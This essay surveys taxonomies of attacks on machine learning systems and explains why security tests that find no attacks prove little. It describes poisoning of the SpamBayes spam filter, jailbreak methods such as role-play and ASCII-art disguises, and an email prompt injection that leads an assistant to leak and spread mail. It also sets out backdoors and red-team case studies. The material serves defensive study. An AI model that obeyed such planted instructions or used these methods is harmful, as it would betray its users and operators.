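# Taxonomies of attacks on machine learning systems and what a lack of found attacks shows

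## Attacks on learning systems and the problem of a search that finds nothing

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on software that learns from data, and of defences against them. For example, researchers have made specially printed glasses that can get a thief past a face-recognition camera. The glasses exploit what the system learned, so changing passwords would not stop this attack as it would stop a thief with a stolen password. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the glasses among many other attacks, which it sorts by criteria such as the attacker's goal and the stage at which the attack happens. Such a scheme is called an attack taxonomy.

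Testers use taxonomies to plan what to try against a system, and they often report finding no attack. Developers then rely on these reports to decide how far to trust the system and what to let it do.

### How a model learns, and where an attacker can interfere

A machine learning model gets its rules from examples rather than from a programmer. In the most familiar setup, a developer collects examples labeled with the right answers, such as emails marked as spam or not spam, and runs a training algorithm on them. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) until the model's answers are close to the right ones. The developer then deploys the model to classify emails that nobody has marked.

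Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have a longer training process. The developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the internet. The developer then trains it on smaller and more carefully chosen material to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. The developer may offer the finished model as an online service or publish its parameters for anyone to download. Other companies build products on the model and connect it to their documents, email or a web browser. If the model can also take actions with such tools and receives the results as new input, the product is an agent.

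An attacker who interferes with training might control part of the training data, its labels, the model's parameters or the code of the training algorithm. Controlling the data is easier than it sounds. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and put new content on them.

After deployment, an attacker usually works from outside, through the model's inputs and outputs. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (Pauling, Gimson and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole system as a pipeline that runs from sensors or stored data, through processing, to the model, and on to whatever acts on the model's output. An attacker can interfere at any point in the pipeline, but most attacks occur in the early stages, where the system collects and prepares its input.

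### The main classes of attack

Evasion means changing an input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong output. Researchers have made an image classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them, though a human driver would still read the signs correctly. Evasion outside the laboratory tends to be cruder. US prosecutors say a New Jersey man got fake driving licences past an identity-checking service by wearing various wigs, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

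Poisoning means corrupting the training data, or the model during training, so that the model later misbehaves. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to mis-train its spam filter so that other malicious emails would get through. In the same year, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and took it down within a day because of what users had taught it. Both systems kept learning from the public after release, so anyone who sent them messages could try to corrupt their training.

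A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when a secret trigger is present. One research group poisoned face-recognition systems so that a physical object, such as sunglasses or earrings, acted as the trigger. The attacker has to interfere twice, once to plant the behaviour and again to present the trigger, and the model can look normal in between.

A privacy attack extracts information about the training data or the model. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with a rare disease. An attacker who works out that a neighbour's record was in the training set learns the neighbour's diagnosis without seeing the record. Other privacy attacks recover pieces of the training text, or reconstruct enough of a company's model to make a working copy.

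A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help that its developer built it to refuse. In one well-known kind, the user asks a chatbot to play a character who has no rules, and the chatbot, in character, gives help it would otherwise refuse. A universal jailbreak works on most or all of the forbidden requests in some domain, such as biological weapons. Studies differ on what share of requests it must work on, so the term means little without a stated threshold.

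Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, so that the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV reach the model as one run of text. The model only predicts what text comes next, and nothing inside it separates instructions from data. Databases once had a similar problem, which engineers fixed by keeping commands and data strictly apart. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fixed this way.

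(Terms vary here. Vassilev and colleagues call the CV trick *indirect* prompt injection, because they also use "prompt injection" for a user who overrides an application's instructions by typing into it directly. It is worth keeping the two apart. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, while in the CV case the user is the victim.)

The classes overlap. For example, someone who poisons a language model's training data can plant a backdoor whose trigger works as a universal jailbreak. There is little point in assigning such an attack to only one of the three classes.

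### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

Calling a system secure makes sense only if we say which attackers it is secure against. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For a spam filter, it might describe someone who wants an advertisement to reach the inbox, can reword the message freely as long as it still sells the product, and knows nothing about the filter except which test messages got through.

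Research on image classifiers often states the attacker's powers as a formula. Take an original image x, an altered image x′, and a measure D of how far apart two images are. The attacker may use any x′ for which

D(x, x′) ≤ ε

where ε is some small number, and wins if the classifier gets x′ wrong. With one common choice of D, this means that the attacker may change every pixel, but none of them by more than ε. Real attackers observe no such limit, as the man with the wigs shows. The attraction of the formula is that everyone can agree on whether an attack counts.

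Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that a security claim without a threat model is usually either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker who is allowed to rewrite the model's parameters will always win. An attack must also stay within the stated threat model to refute a claim. If a developer claims resistance only to changes smaller than ε, a researcher who succeeds with a larger change may have learned something important about the system's usefulness, but has not refuted the claim.

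Attacks differ widely in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can send inputs and see the outputs but knows little or nothing else. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the model's general design but not its parameters. Most people who attack a commercial chatbot have only black-box access, while anyone who downloads a model with published parameters has white-box access.

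Testers often grant themselves white-box access, even where a real attacker would lack it, to learn the worst case. A system that withstands attackers who know everything about it will also withstand those who know less, but resisting less informed attackers doesn't show that it would resist fully informed ones. Secrecy is also a poor defence, because an attacker can train a substitute model that imitates the target, and attacks developed on the substitute often work on the target too. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows how the system works and lacks only the key, and Carlini and colleagues want the same assumption made in machine learning.

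Attacks also differ in whether they respond to the defence. A static attack, such as a file of jailbreak prompts collected last year, does not change in response to its target. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted for the particular defence it faces. White-box access makes adapting easier, but an attacker can also adapt by watching which attempts fail and changing the next one.

Whether an attack is adapted to the defence can decide the outcome of a test. Many attacks on image classifiers compute the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the model's error fastest. Some defences scramble the gradient, so the standard attack changes the pixels in a useless direction and fails, even though the same images would still fool the classifier. An attacker who recognises this can find those images another way, for example by querying the model and estimating the gradient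 from its outputs. Carlini and colleagues consider a test that uses only non-adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility".

### Red teaming and the attack success rate

Red teaming is testing a system by playing the attacker. The red team may consist of people, other AI models, or both. Much red teaming aims to find examples of bad behaviour and unanticipated kinds of failure, rather than to produce a number. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe this use as a type of "existence proof". Increasingly, though, red teams also report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of requests, on which an attack works.

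Those are two different denominators and they can give wildly different figures. Suppose a model gives way to a certain forbidden request once in every hundred tries. Counted by attempts, the success rate is 1%. But if the tester may try the same request 392 times and counts it as a success when any try works, the chance of success is

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

or about 98%. The odd number comes from a real comparison of two jailbreaking methods, in which one method got 392 outputs for each request and its rival got one. The first scored 89% and the second 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues object that the two figures measure different things, so they cannot show which method is better. A low rate needs the same scrutiny, since it may only mean that each request got a single try.

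Somebody also has to decide whether each attempt worked. With thousands of outputs to read, testers usually hand the job to a judge, which may be another model or a simple program that looks for certain words. Judges make mistakes in both directions. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With one try per request, the rate that the tester can expect to record is

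tα + f(1 − α)

which equals α only if the judge is perfect or its two kinds of error happen to cancel out.

### When the search finds nothing

One working attack settles the question. If the threat model lets attackers type whatever they like into a chatbot, and a tester types something that gets forbidden help out of it, then the chatbot is insecure under that threat model, however many other testers failed. No single test can settle the opposite claim in this way. Security is what Carlini and colleagues call a "negative goal", because it requires that no attack should work, and testers only ever try some of them. (The security researcher Cormac Herley has built a general argument on this asymmetry.)

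A search for attacks may find none. The best-case explanation for this null result is that the system is secure under the threat model.

A search can also find nothing because it was weak. Its detection probability, the chance that it would have found an attack if one existed, can be tiny even when the effort looks large. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail, but an attacker who chooses inputs intelligently might find a failure in an afternoon. Carlini and colleagues also warn that attacks very often fail because the tester made a correctable mistake in applying them. Vassilev and colleagues note that current evaluation methods may miss weaknesses that attackers with "more time, resourcing, or luck" could exploit.

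An attack may also have worked without the tester recognising it. Suppose a model complies with 2% of forbidden requests, and a team tries 100 of them once each. If the team's judge recognises every success, the team has about a 13% chance of recording none. If the judge misses half of the successes, that chance rises to about 37%, even though the model's answers are the same.

A test report may say that no attacks were found for several different reasons. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know what the testers did, and a taxonomy gives testers a way to record which kinds of attack they tried. A team that tried role-play and unusual encodings, and never planted an instruction in a document, has learned something about jailbreaks but nothing about prompt injection. The number of attacks tried can also mislead. Two standard attacks on image classifiers are almost identical except that one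 starts with a random step, so running both adds little to running one. Sorting attacks into classes makes it easier to see when similar attacks have inflated the count. It doesn't help with attacks that nobody has described yet, because the taxonomy has no class for them.

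## From spam filters to the NIST taxonomy: sorting attacks by goal, capability and stage

An influential way of sorting attacks came from research on spam filters and intrusion detectors, which watch a network's traffic for signs of a break-in. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) described attacks along three axes, which they called influence, security violation and specificity.

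Influence describes whether the attacker interferes with training. In a causative attack, such as poisoning, the attacker changes what the system learns by changing its training data. In an exploratory attack, such as evasion, the attacker leaves training alone and looks for mistakes the trained system already makes.

Security violation concerns the kind of error the attacker wants. In an integrity attack, something harmful gets past the system, such as spam that reaches the inbox. In an availability attack, the system makes so many errors that people can no longer use it. Making a filter throw away half of its owner's real email is an availability attack, even if the filter still catches all the spam.

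Specificity concerns how choosy the attacker is. A spammer who would be happy for any advertisement to get through can attack indiscriminately, while one who needs a particular message to get through must mount a targeted attack. There are degrees in between, but taking just the two ends of each axis gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, later worked out an example of each for a spam filter:

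| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative, targeted** | Mis-train the filter to pass one planned spam message | Mis-train the filter to block one particular real message |
| **Causative, indiscriminate** | Mis-train the filter to pass any one of several spam messages | Mis-train the filter to block real email in general |
| **Exploratory, targeted** | Disguise one chosen spam message until it passes | Send spam in one person's name, so that angry replies flood their inbox |
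| **Exploratory, indiscriminate** | Try many spam messages to see which ones pass | Do the same to anyone in an organisation |

Mis-training a filter to pass spam takes some ingenuity, because the attacker's training messages have to look harmless. Many filters count words and ignore their order. The attacker can take the words of a planned sales pitch, rearrange them into an innocent message and send that first. A filter that learns to accept the innocent message will then accept the pitch, since both contain the same words. (This works badly if the pitch needs words that already mark it strongly as spam.)

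The influence axis also determines the order in which the attacker and defender act. In an exploratory attack, the defender picks a learning algorithm and trains it on data the attacker can't influence, and then the attacker picks inputs. In a causative attack, the attacker also acts before training. The security violation and specificity axes determine which errors harm the defender most.

The flooded inbox is an odd example because the attacker doesn't target the part of the filter that learns. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues found that exploratory availability attacks on learning components were uncommon, and suspected that attackers had easier ways to disable a service. But they suggested that a spammer could overload a filter that analyses pictures by sending emails that contain them, which take longer to process. The axes had already defined this class of attack before researchers developed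 energy-latency attacks, in which the attacker sends a model inputs chosen to make it use as much computation as possible.

### Poisoning SpamBayes

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues carried out causative availability attacks on SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They imagined an organisation that retrains its filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on all the email its members receive. Anyone who can email the organisation can then add to the training data.

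The attackers in the experiment worked under two restrictions. They could write anything in the body of an email but had little control over its headers, and the organisation always labeled their emails as spam. These correctly labeled emails were still enough to damage the filter.

SpamBayes gives each word w a score between 0 and 1. Ignoring a correction for rarely seen words, the score is

N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w))

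where N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and real emails in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word. A score near 1 points to spam. For a new email, the filter combines the scores of up to 150 of the most telling words into an overall score, also between 0 and 1. By default it labels the email as real up to 0.15, as spam above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between.

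Suppose the training set has 5,000 emails of each kind, and the word "plumber" occurs in 2 spam emails and 18 real ones. Its score is 0.1, so it counts as good evidence that an email is real. The attacker then sends 101 emails that each contain an entire dictionary. The filter trains on them as spam, which raises the number of spam emails containing "plumber" to 103 and its score to about 0.85. The same happens to thousands of other uncommon words, so a real email about a blocked sink now looks like spam.

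Nelson and colleagues tested this by training the filter on 10,000 emails, half of them spam, from a public collection of 92,189. They tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most common words in postings to Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. The Usenet list did more damage because it contained slang and common misspellings. Adding 101 attack emails built from that list, about 1% of the training set, made the filter misclassify 36% of real email. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would gain nothing from a filter in that state.

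The 1% figure somewhat understates how much text the attacker must send, because each attack email is enormous. With 204 attack emails, or 2% of messages, the Usenet attack added 6.4 times as many words as all the original email contained. An administrator who looked at the size of incoming messages might well notice. Still, theory also suggests that an attacker who controls a small share of the training data can be dangerous. Barreno and colleagues cite a result by Michael Kearns and Ming Li, who studied attackers with full control over some of the training examples. If a learner may get at most a fraction ε of its answers wrong, it cannot in general succeed once the attacker controls ε/(1 + ε) of the examples. For an error rate of 1%, that is 0.99% of the data.

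The dictionary attack is indiscriminate. As an example of a targeted attack, Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid. The contractor sends spam containing words the bid is likely to use, such as the names of the rival's products and employees, so that the filter hides the bid when it arrives.

They showed that both attacks are the best of their kind. The attacker wants the attack email, once the filter has trained on it, to raise the expected spam score of the victim's next real email as much as possible. Adding a word to the attack email doesn't change the scores of other words, and raising a word's score never lowers the overall score of a message containing it. Adding more words that the next email might contain therefore always helps. An attacker who knows nothing about that email should include every possible word, which a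 dictionary approximates in practice, while one who knows it exactly needs only the words it contains.

Most attackers fall between those two, so Nelson and colleagues varied how much of a target email the attacker could guess. They used 20 target emails and sent 300 attack emails to a filter trained on 5,000 messages. (They give the 300 as 16% of the original training set, but it is 6%.) An attacker who guessed only 30% of the words changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker kept the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. These percentages are rough because there were so few targets, but the attack clearly worked better when the attacker could guess more of the email.

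They also tried a defence that works by searching for attacks. Before accepting an email for training, the defender trains one small filter with it and one without it, then compares how well the two classify a sample of 50 known messages. The defender discards the email if it lowers accuracy too much. This caught every dictionary email in the test and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam emails. Each dictionary email reduced the number of real messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4.

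The same check was useless against the targeted attack, because the attacker's email harms a bid that hasn't arrived yet and so isn't among the 50 known messages. A defender who ran the check would see no harmful email and might conclude that the training set was clean. The check is very likely to detect one class of poisoning but almost never detects another, so its output looks the same whether or not the second class is present.

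### Describing what the attacker knows

The SpamBayes results depend heavily on the attacker's knowledge, which the three axes leave out. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues made the usual assumption that the attacker knows the learning algorithm.

The computer scientist Battista Biggio and his colleagues later gave knowledge a notation of its own. They write it as

θ = (D, X, f, w)

where D is the training data, X the set of features (the measurements that the model takes from each input, such as which words an email contains), f the learning algorithm and w the trained model's parameters. A white-box attacker has all four. An attacker who lacks one of them may be able to put a substitute in its place. For example, a spammer might know the algorithm and features, collect similar emails to stand in for D, and train a model on them to estimate w. This is more informative than calling the attacker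 "gray-box", since two gray-box attackers may have nothing in common except that neither knows everything.

Biggio mentions such a substitution in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a 2012 paper with Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov. (A support vector machine is a classifier that learns a boundary between two kinds of example.) To analyze the worst case, they assumed that the attacker knows the actual training data. They considered this generally unrealistic, but noted that a real attacker could gather a substitute set from the same source.

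Biggio and colleagues also state an attack as a problem in constrained optimisation. The attacker looks for the altered data x′ that solves

maximise A(x′, θ), with x′ in Φ(x)

Here A measures how well the attack achieves its goal, as far as the attacker can tell from θ, and Φ(x) is the set of modified versions of the original data x that the attacker can produce. In the common threat model for image classifiers, Φ(x) contains every image within a distance ε of x. For poisoning, x′ is a set of training examples. The attacker has to train a model on each candidate set to evaluate it, and that training is itself an optimisation problem. Finding the best poisoning set for a large model is therefore very hard computationally, even for an attacker who knows everything about the model.

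This notation helps interpret null results because it separates what an attacker may do from how well a tester searched. A tester who tries a thousand candidates in Φ(x) and reports the best has found a lower bound on A, and the true maximum may be far higher. SpamBayes is unusual because its scoring is simple enough for researchers to work out the best attack by reasoning.

Occasionally one can get a bound from the other side, on what any attacker could achieve. Barreno and colleagues did this for a very simple intrusion detector. It treats each piece of network traffic as a point in space, draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training points, and raises an alarm for anything outside. It keeps retraining on whatever fell inside. An attacker can place points just inside the edge, wait for the average to shift, and repeat until the sphere covers the intrusion they have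 in mind. If the detector starts with N training points and the sphere has to move by d radii, the attacker needs at least

N(e^d − 1)

points. With 1,000 initial points, moving the sphere by two radii takes at least 6,389 attack points, and moving it by four takes about 53,600. The bound holds for every attacker who uses this kind of poisoning, including those with ideas that nobody has tried. Unfortunately it holds only for this detector, which Barreno and colleagues chose because they could analyse it exactly.

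### What NIST added

By the 2020s, researchers had attacked many kinds of system besides spam filters, and different communities used different words for the same thing. Vassilev and colleagues wrote the NIST taxonomy to standardise the language. It sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's objective, capabilities and knowledge.

The taxonomy first divides AI systems into predictive AI, which assigns a label or number to an input, as a spam filter does, and generative AI, which produces new content such as text or images. Each type has its own list of attack classes, although many classes appear on both lists.

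For both types, the main division by stage is between training and deployment. The stages are more complicated for generative AI, because different organisations often handle them. A weakness introduced by the company that trains the original model can end up in thousands of products, and each product can add weaknesses that the company could not have tested for.

Vassilev and colleagues keep integrity and availability as objectives and add privacy. For generative AI they also add misuse, in which someone gets around the restrictions that the system's owner has placed on it. Jailbreaks belong here. Slightly simplified, the classes under each objective are:

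| Objective | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Availability:** stop others from using the system | Data and model poisoning; energy-latency attacks | Data poisoning; direct prompting; prompt injection |
| **Integrity:** make the system produce what the attacker wants | Evasion; targeted poisoning; backdoors; model poisoning | Targeted poisoning; backdoors; direct prompting; prompt injection |
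| **Privacy:** learn something confidential | Reconstructing training data; membership inference; property inference; model extraction | Extracting training data or hidden instructions; leaking a user's data; prompt injection |
| **Misuse:** get around the owner's restrictions | None | Direct prompting, including jailbreaks; further training that removes refusals |

In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model instead of its training data, for example by publishing a doctored model for others to download. Membership inference is working out whether a certain record was in the training data. Property inference is learning something about the data as a whole, such as what share of the patients in it had a certain disease. Model extraction is copying a model, or learning details of its design, by sending it queries. Direct prompting is any attack that a system's main user carries out by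 typing into it.

Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities for predictive AI. Five are control of the training data, control of the model, control of the inputs at deployment, control of the source code, and the ability to send queries. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction, meaning that the attacker cannot choose the labels on the training data. For generative AI they list four capabilities, and the new one is resource control, which prompt injection depends on. An attacker has resource control if they can change a document, web page or email that the model will later read.

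The index of attack classes also lists supply-chain attacks alongside attackers' objectives. A supply chain is a route into the system, and an attacker who uses it still has an objective, so the top level of the index mixes goals with methods. This does little harm in a reference work, but a tester who works through the headings one by one should know that they overlap.

In the earlier edition, from 2023, the fourth attacker objective for generative AI was abuse, which covered attackers who use prompt injection to turn a system to their own purposes. The 2025 edition replaces abuse with misuse and lists prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy. It also has a separate section on the security of agents. NIST intends to keep updating the taxonomy, but in November 2026 its web page for the 2025 edition still listed no successor. A June 2025 note there reports an error on the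 page where the index of classes begins, to be corrected in a future edition.

### Sorting three attacks

A good way to see what the scheme can do is to try it on particular cases.

The contractor who poisons a spam filter to hide a rival's bid is attacking a predictive system during training, and controls some of the training data but not its labels. The attack's objective is harder to classify because definitions of availability differ. Nelson and colleagues call it an availability attack, because the filter blocks a real email. Vassilev and colleagues mostly reserve availability for attacks that degrade a model's performance overall, and treat poisoning aimed at a few chosen inputs as a violation of integrity. Under their definitions, the contractor's attack is targeted poisoning, a type of integrity attack. If a team reports that its tests found no integrity attacks on a filter, the reader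 needs to know which definition the team used.

How much the attacker knows is also open to dispute. Vassilev and colleagues describe Nelson and colleagues' poisoning attack on spam filters as white-box, meaning the attacker knows the algorithm, the features, the training data and the model. Nelson and colleagues say that in many cases the attacker may know only the language of the victim's emails. Their account seems better, since a dictionary attack needs no access to the victim's email. Someone who read only the NIST description might think that keeping the training data secret would prevent the attack.

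The next case comes from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Researchers trained a model to imitate the email protection system of the security company Proofpoint, then used what they learned from the imitation to get emails past the real system. The system is predictive, the attack takes place after deployment, and the attackers work from outside. Their first objective is model extraction, which counts as a privacy attack, and their second is evasion, which counts as an integrity attack. Vassilev and colleagues note that model extraction is often a step towards another attack, and a tester who only tries each class separately could miss an attack that needs both.

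The last example is prompt injection on an agent. An attacker sends a message with hidden instructions to someone whose AI assistant can read and send email. When the assistant reads the message, it forwards private emails to the attacker.

- **System:** generative AI, in the form of an agent.
- **Stage:** deployment. The model's training is untouched.
- **Capability:** resource control. The attacker can put an email in the inbox and needs no access to the assistant.
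- **Knowledge:** possibly very little. It may be enough to guess that the victim uses such an assistant.
- **Objective:** privacy, because confidential emails leak. It is also integrity, because the assistant carries out the attacker's task instead of the user's.

Vassilev and colleagues accept such mixtures. In a similar attack, which they call a "blend" of integrity and privacy, hidden instructions make a chatbot coax information out of its user and then leak it. Even within privacy, the email case matches two entries in the index, indirect prompt injection (the attacker's method) and "compromising connected resources" (the result). If two teams each counted the classes they had tested, one could count this attack once and the other twice.

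The same assistant could also spread an attack. If the hidden instructions tell it to send similar emails to everyone in the user's address book, recipients' assistants may do the same if they work similarly. The user is then both a victim and the unwitting source of the next attack. The scheme classifies each step well enough but has no natural way to record how the steps are connected.

The NIST taxonomy covers only attacks that exploit the way systems learn from data, so it leaves out some attacks that do the same harm by other means. For example, a thief who breaks into a developer's servers and copies a model's parameters takes the same thing as in model extraction, and more completely, but does so by exploiting an ordinary computer. Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks to traditional cybersecurity. This is a sensible boundary for a reference work, but attackers have no reason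 to keep to it. A team could work through every class of privacy attack in the taxonomy, find no way to extract the model, and still overlook an unsecured server that holds its parameters.

An attack that relies on compression is harder to classify. Developers often compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely so that it can run on a phone. Researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare a language model that seems harmless at full precision but becomes harmful after compression by a widely used method. The nearest class is model poisoning, since the attacker made the model. The attack also resembles a backdoor, but the NIST glossary defines a backdoor by a pattern in the input, and here the victim triggers the harmful behaviour by compressing the model. Testers could examine the full-precision version thoroughly and find nothing, because the harmful behaviour appears only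 after compression.

### Why NIST expects defences to fail

Vassilev and colleagues also describe defences against each class of attack, and the limits of those defences. Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions. No comparable proofs exist for widely used learning algorithms, so developers mostly adopt a defence because it seems to work. New defences often look powerful but quickly fail against kinds of attack their designers had not foreseen.

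The defences that have held up best against evasion have drawbacks. In adversarial training, the developer generates attacks during training and teaches the model to respond to them correctly. This makes the model more robust but usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, and it takes a lot of computation. Checking a model mathematically gives firmer assurance but is difficult for large models.

Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist, showed that detecting adversarial inputs is about as hard as building a classifier that labels them correctly. Methods for finding backdoors can also miss attacks. Some try to reconstruct the trigger, assuming it is a fixed pattern in a fixed place. They can work well when this is true, but researchers have made triggers that move around or change with the input. Finding no backdoor with such a method is therefore little evidence that other kinds are absent.

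Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical finding that if a model has any chance of showing an unwanted behaviour, there are prompts that will bring it out. Safety training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it would still leave such jailbreaks possible. If so, testers who find no jailbreaks should usually conclude that they are hard to find, rather than that there are none.

Testing before release is still useful. Vassilev and colleagues argue that it can close off many routes of attack and make a successful attack too difficult for most would-be attackers. Because attackers' resources differ, a test that finds no attacks may be reassuring about a teenager with little money but nearly irrelevant to a well-funded intelligence agency.

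They also suggest designing systems to account for the model sometimes doing what an attacker wants. A company might let one model read untrusted emails and let a different model send emails, with only a narrow channel between the two. A prompt injection could then succeed against the first model and still achieve little. Someone judging such a product would want to know how often injections succeed and what an attacker gains when they do.

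### Could a taxonomy be complete?

Some of the axes cover every possible attack, including those nobody has thought of yet. The influence axis does this because every attack either interferes with training or doesn't. Knowledge can be divided just as completely, since an attacker has each of the four parts of θ, has a substitute for it, or has neither.

The attacker's goals are harder to list completely. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues listed only integrity and availability. They noted that an attacker might learn confidential facts about the training data by studying a model's decisions, but their table has no place for such an attack. NIST's scheme has privacy as a third goal. Generative AI then made a fourth necessary, because a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon may be working perfectly, with every answer accurate and nobody's data exposed. The list has grown as people built new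 kinds of system and found new things to want from them. Adding "anything else the owner objects to" would make it complete, but would give a tester no idea what to try.

The list of attack classes is more obviously open-ended. Vassilev and colleagues describe their taxonomy as a starting point, not an exhaustive list, and count more than 11,354 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024. Nobody could have listed prompt injection in 2006, when no product ran on a language model that followed instructions. Yet it fits easily on the old axes, since it is exploratory, can violate integrity or availability, and may be targeted or not. So we can use a complete set of axes to classify a new attack once somebody has found it, but the axes don't help much with finding it.

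A well-known class of attacks can have an unlimited number of members. Vassilev and colleagues describe a family of jailbreaks that use inputs the model understands but that look unlike anything in its safety training. One example is translating a request into a less common language. In another, researchers drew a forbidden word with keyboard characters, and chatbots that refused the plain word gave harmful information in response to the drawing. A tester who has tried ten such disguises has tested the class in some sense, but there are always more to try.

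Barreno and colleagues saw the consequence for testing in 2006. If developers judge a learning algorithm by how it performs against a particular type of attack, they warned, attackers will respond with classes of attack that the evaluation represented poorly. A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose a system has exactly one working attack, which belongs to class i with probability qᵢ, and that a team's tests in class i would find it with probability dᵢ. The detection probability of the whole search is then

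q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + q₃d₃ + …

where the sum runs over every class, including those that are missing from the taxonomy. If the listed classes have 80% of the probability between them, and the team's tests in each would find the attack half of the time, the search has a 40% chance of finding it. Better tests within the listed classes can raise this to 80% at most. To do better than that, somebody has to look outside the list, and the team has no data from which to estimate how much of the probability lies there.

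## MITRE ATLAS and the use of taxonomies to plan tests

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, the catalogue that includes the attack on Proofpoint's email protection. Unlike the NIST taxonomy, ATLAS describes attacks as sequences of steps. Some steps don't involve machine learning, such as logging in with somebody else's account.

### How ATLAS works

ATLAS follows the pattern of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. Its top level is a list of tactics, the things an attacker tries to achieve on the way to the final goal. Version 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) defines 16 tactics. Fourteen have counterparts in ATT&CK, including reconnaissance (gathering information about the target), initial access, persistence (keeping that access after a restart or a changed password), exfiltration (getting data out) and impact (the final harm).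 The other two are specific to AI. "AI model access" covers everything from sending a model queries to knowing its internals, and "AI attack staging" means preparing the attack, for instance by training a substitute model.

Each tactic has techniques, which are methods of achieving it, and some techniques have sub-techniques. MITRE displays them in a matrix with one column for each tactic. A technique may appear in several columns. Fooling a model, for example, can be a way into a system, a way to avoid detection, or the final harm. The columns roughly follow the order of an attack, though attackers can skip some tactics and return to others.

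MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced a maturity rating for each technique in September 2025. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" means a real attacker has used it. ATLAS also links techniques to mitigations and to case studies of exercises and real incidents.

The catalogue has grown quickly. MITRE (2021) launched it with 30 techniques and 13 case studies. By September 2025 it had 66 techniques and 33 case studies, and a copy of the May 2026 release in AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) lists 101 techniques. EC-Council, a security training company, counts 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques, along with 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. MITRE now publishes a new release every month, so these figures soon go out of date.

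Much of ATLAS's recent growth concerns agents. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe a project with 16 companies that contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, and expanded the coverage of agents and language models. One agent technique is context poisoning, in which the attacker plants instructions in an agent's memory or conversation so that they outlast the message that carried them. Another is "clickbait", which lures a web-browsing agent into clicking something harmful. In October 2025 MITRE also added lateral movement, a tactic in which attackers move from one system to another. MITRE notes in its description of the tactic that agents often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

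In February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks on its user's computer with little supervision. The investigation covered four cases reported within ten days and led to seven new techniques. In one case, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet and could read the passwords and keys for the applications connected to them. The report lists mitigations for three techniques, including changing an agent's configuration, as "Still Under Investigation", so a technique can enter the matrix before anybody knows how to stop it.

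### One case study, step by step

In 2020 Microsoft's red team set out to disrupt an internal service on Azure, the company's cloud platform. ATLAS describes the exercise in eight steps, with about a sentence for each. PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption* reproduces the record on a website that republishes ATLAS data. In outline, the team did the following:

| Step | Tactic | What the team did |
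|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | Gathered information about the target model |
| 2 | Initial access | Entered the network with a valid account |
| 3 | Collection | Found the model file and the training data |
| 4 | Exfiltration | Copied both out of the network |
| 5 | AI attack staging | Used the copies to make adversarial inputs offline |
| 6 | AI model access | Reached the live model through an exposed interface |
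| 7 | AI attack staging | Checked that the inputs worked on the live model |
| 8 | Impact | Sent the inputs again and achieved its goal |

This attack is hard to classify by its goal. The team wanted to disrupt a service, which suggests availability, but the last step is evasion, which Vassilev and colleagues put under integrity. Neither label covers the theft of the model, which gave the team white-box access. The team could then develop its inputs on its own machines without sending the live service queries that might have raised an alarm.

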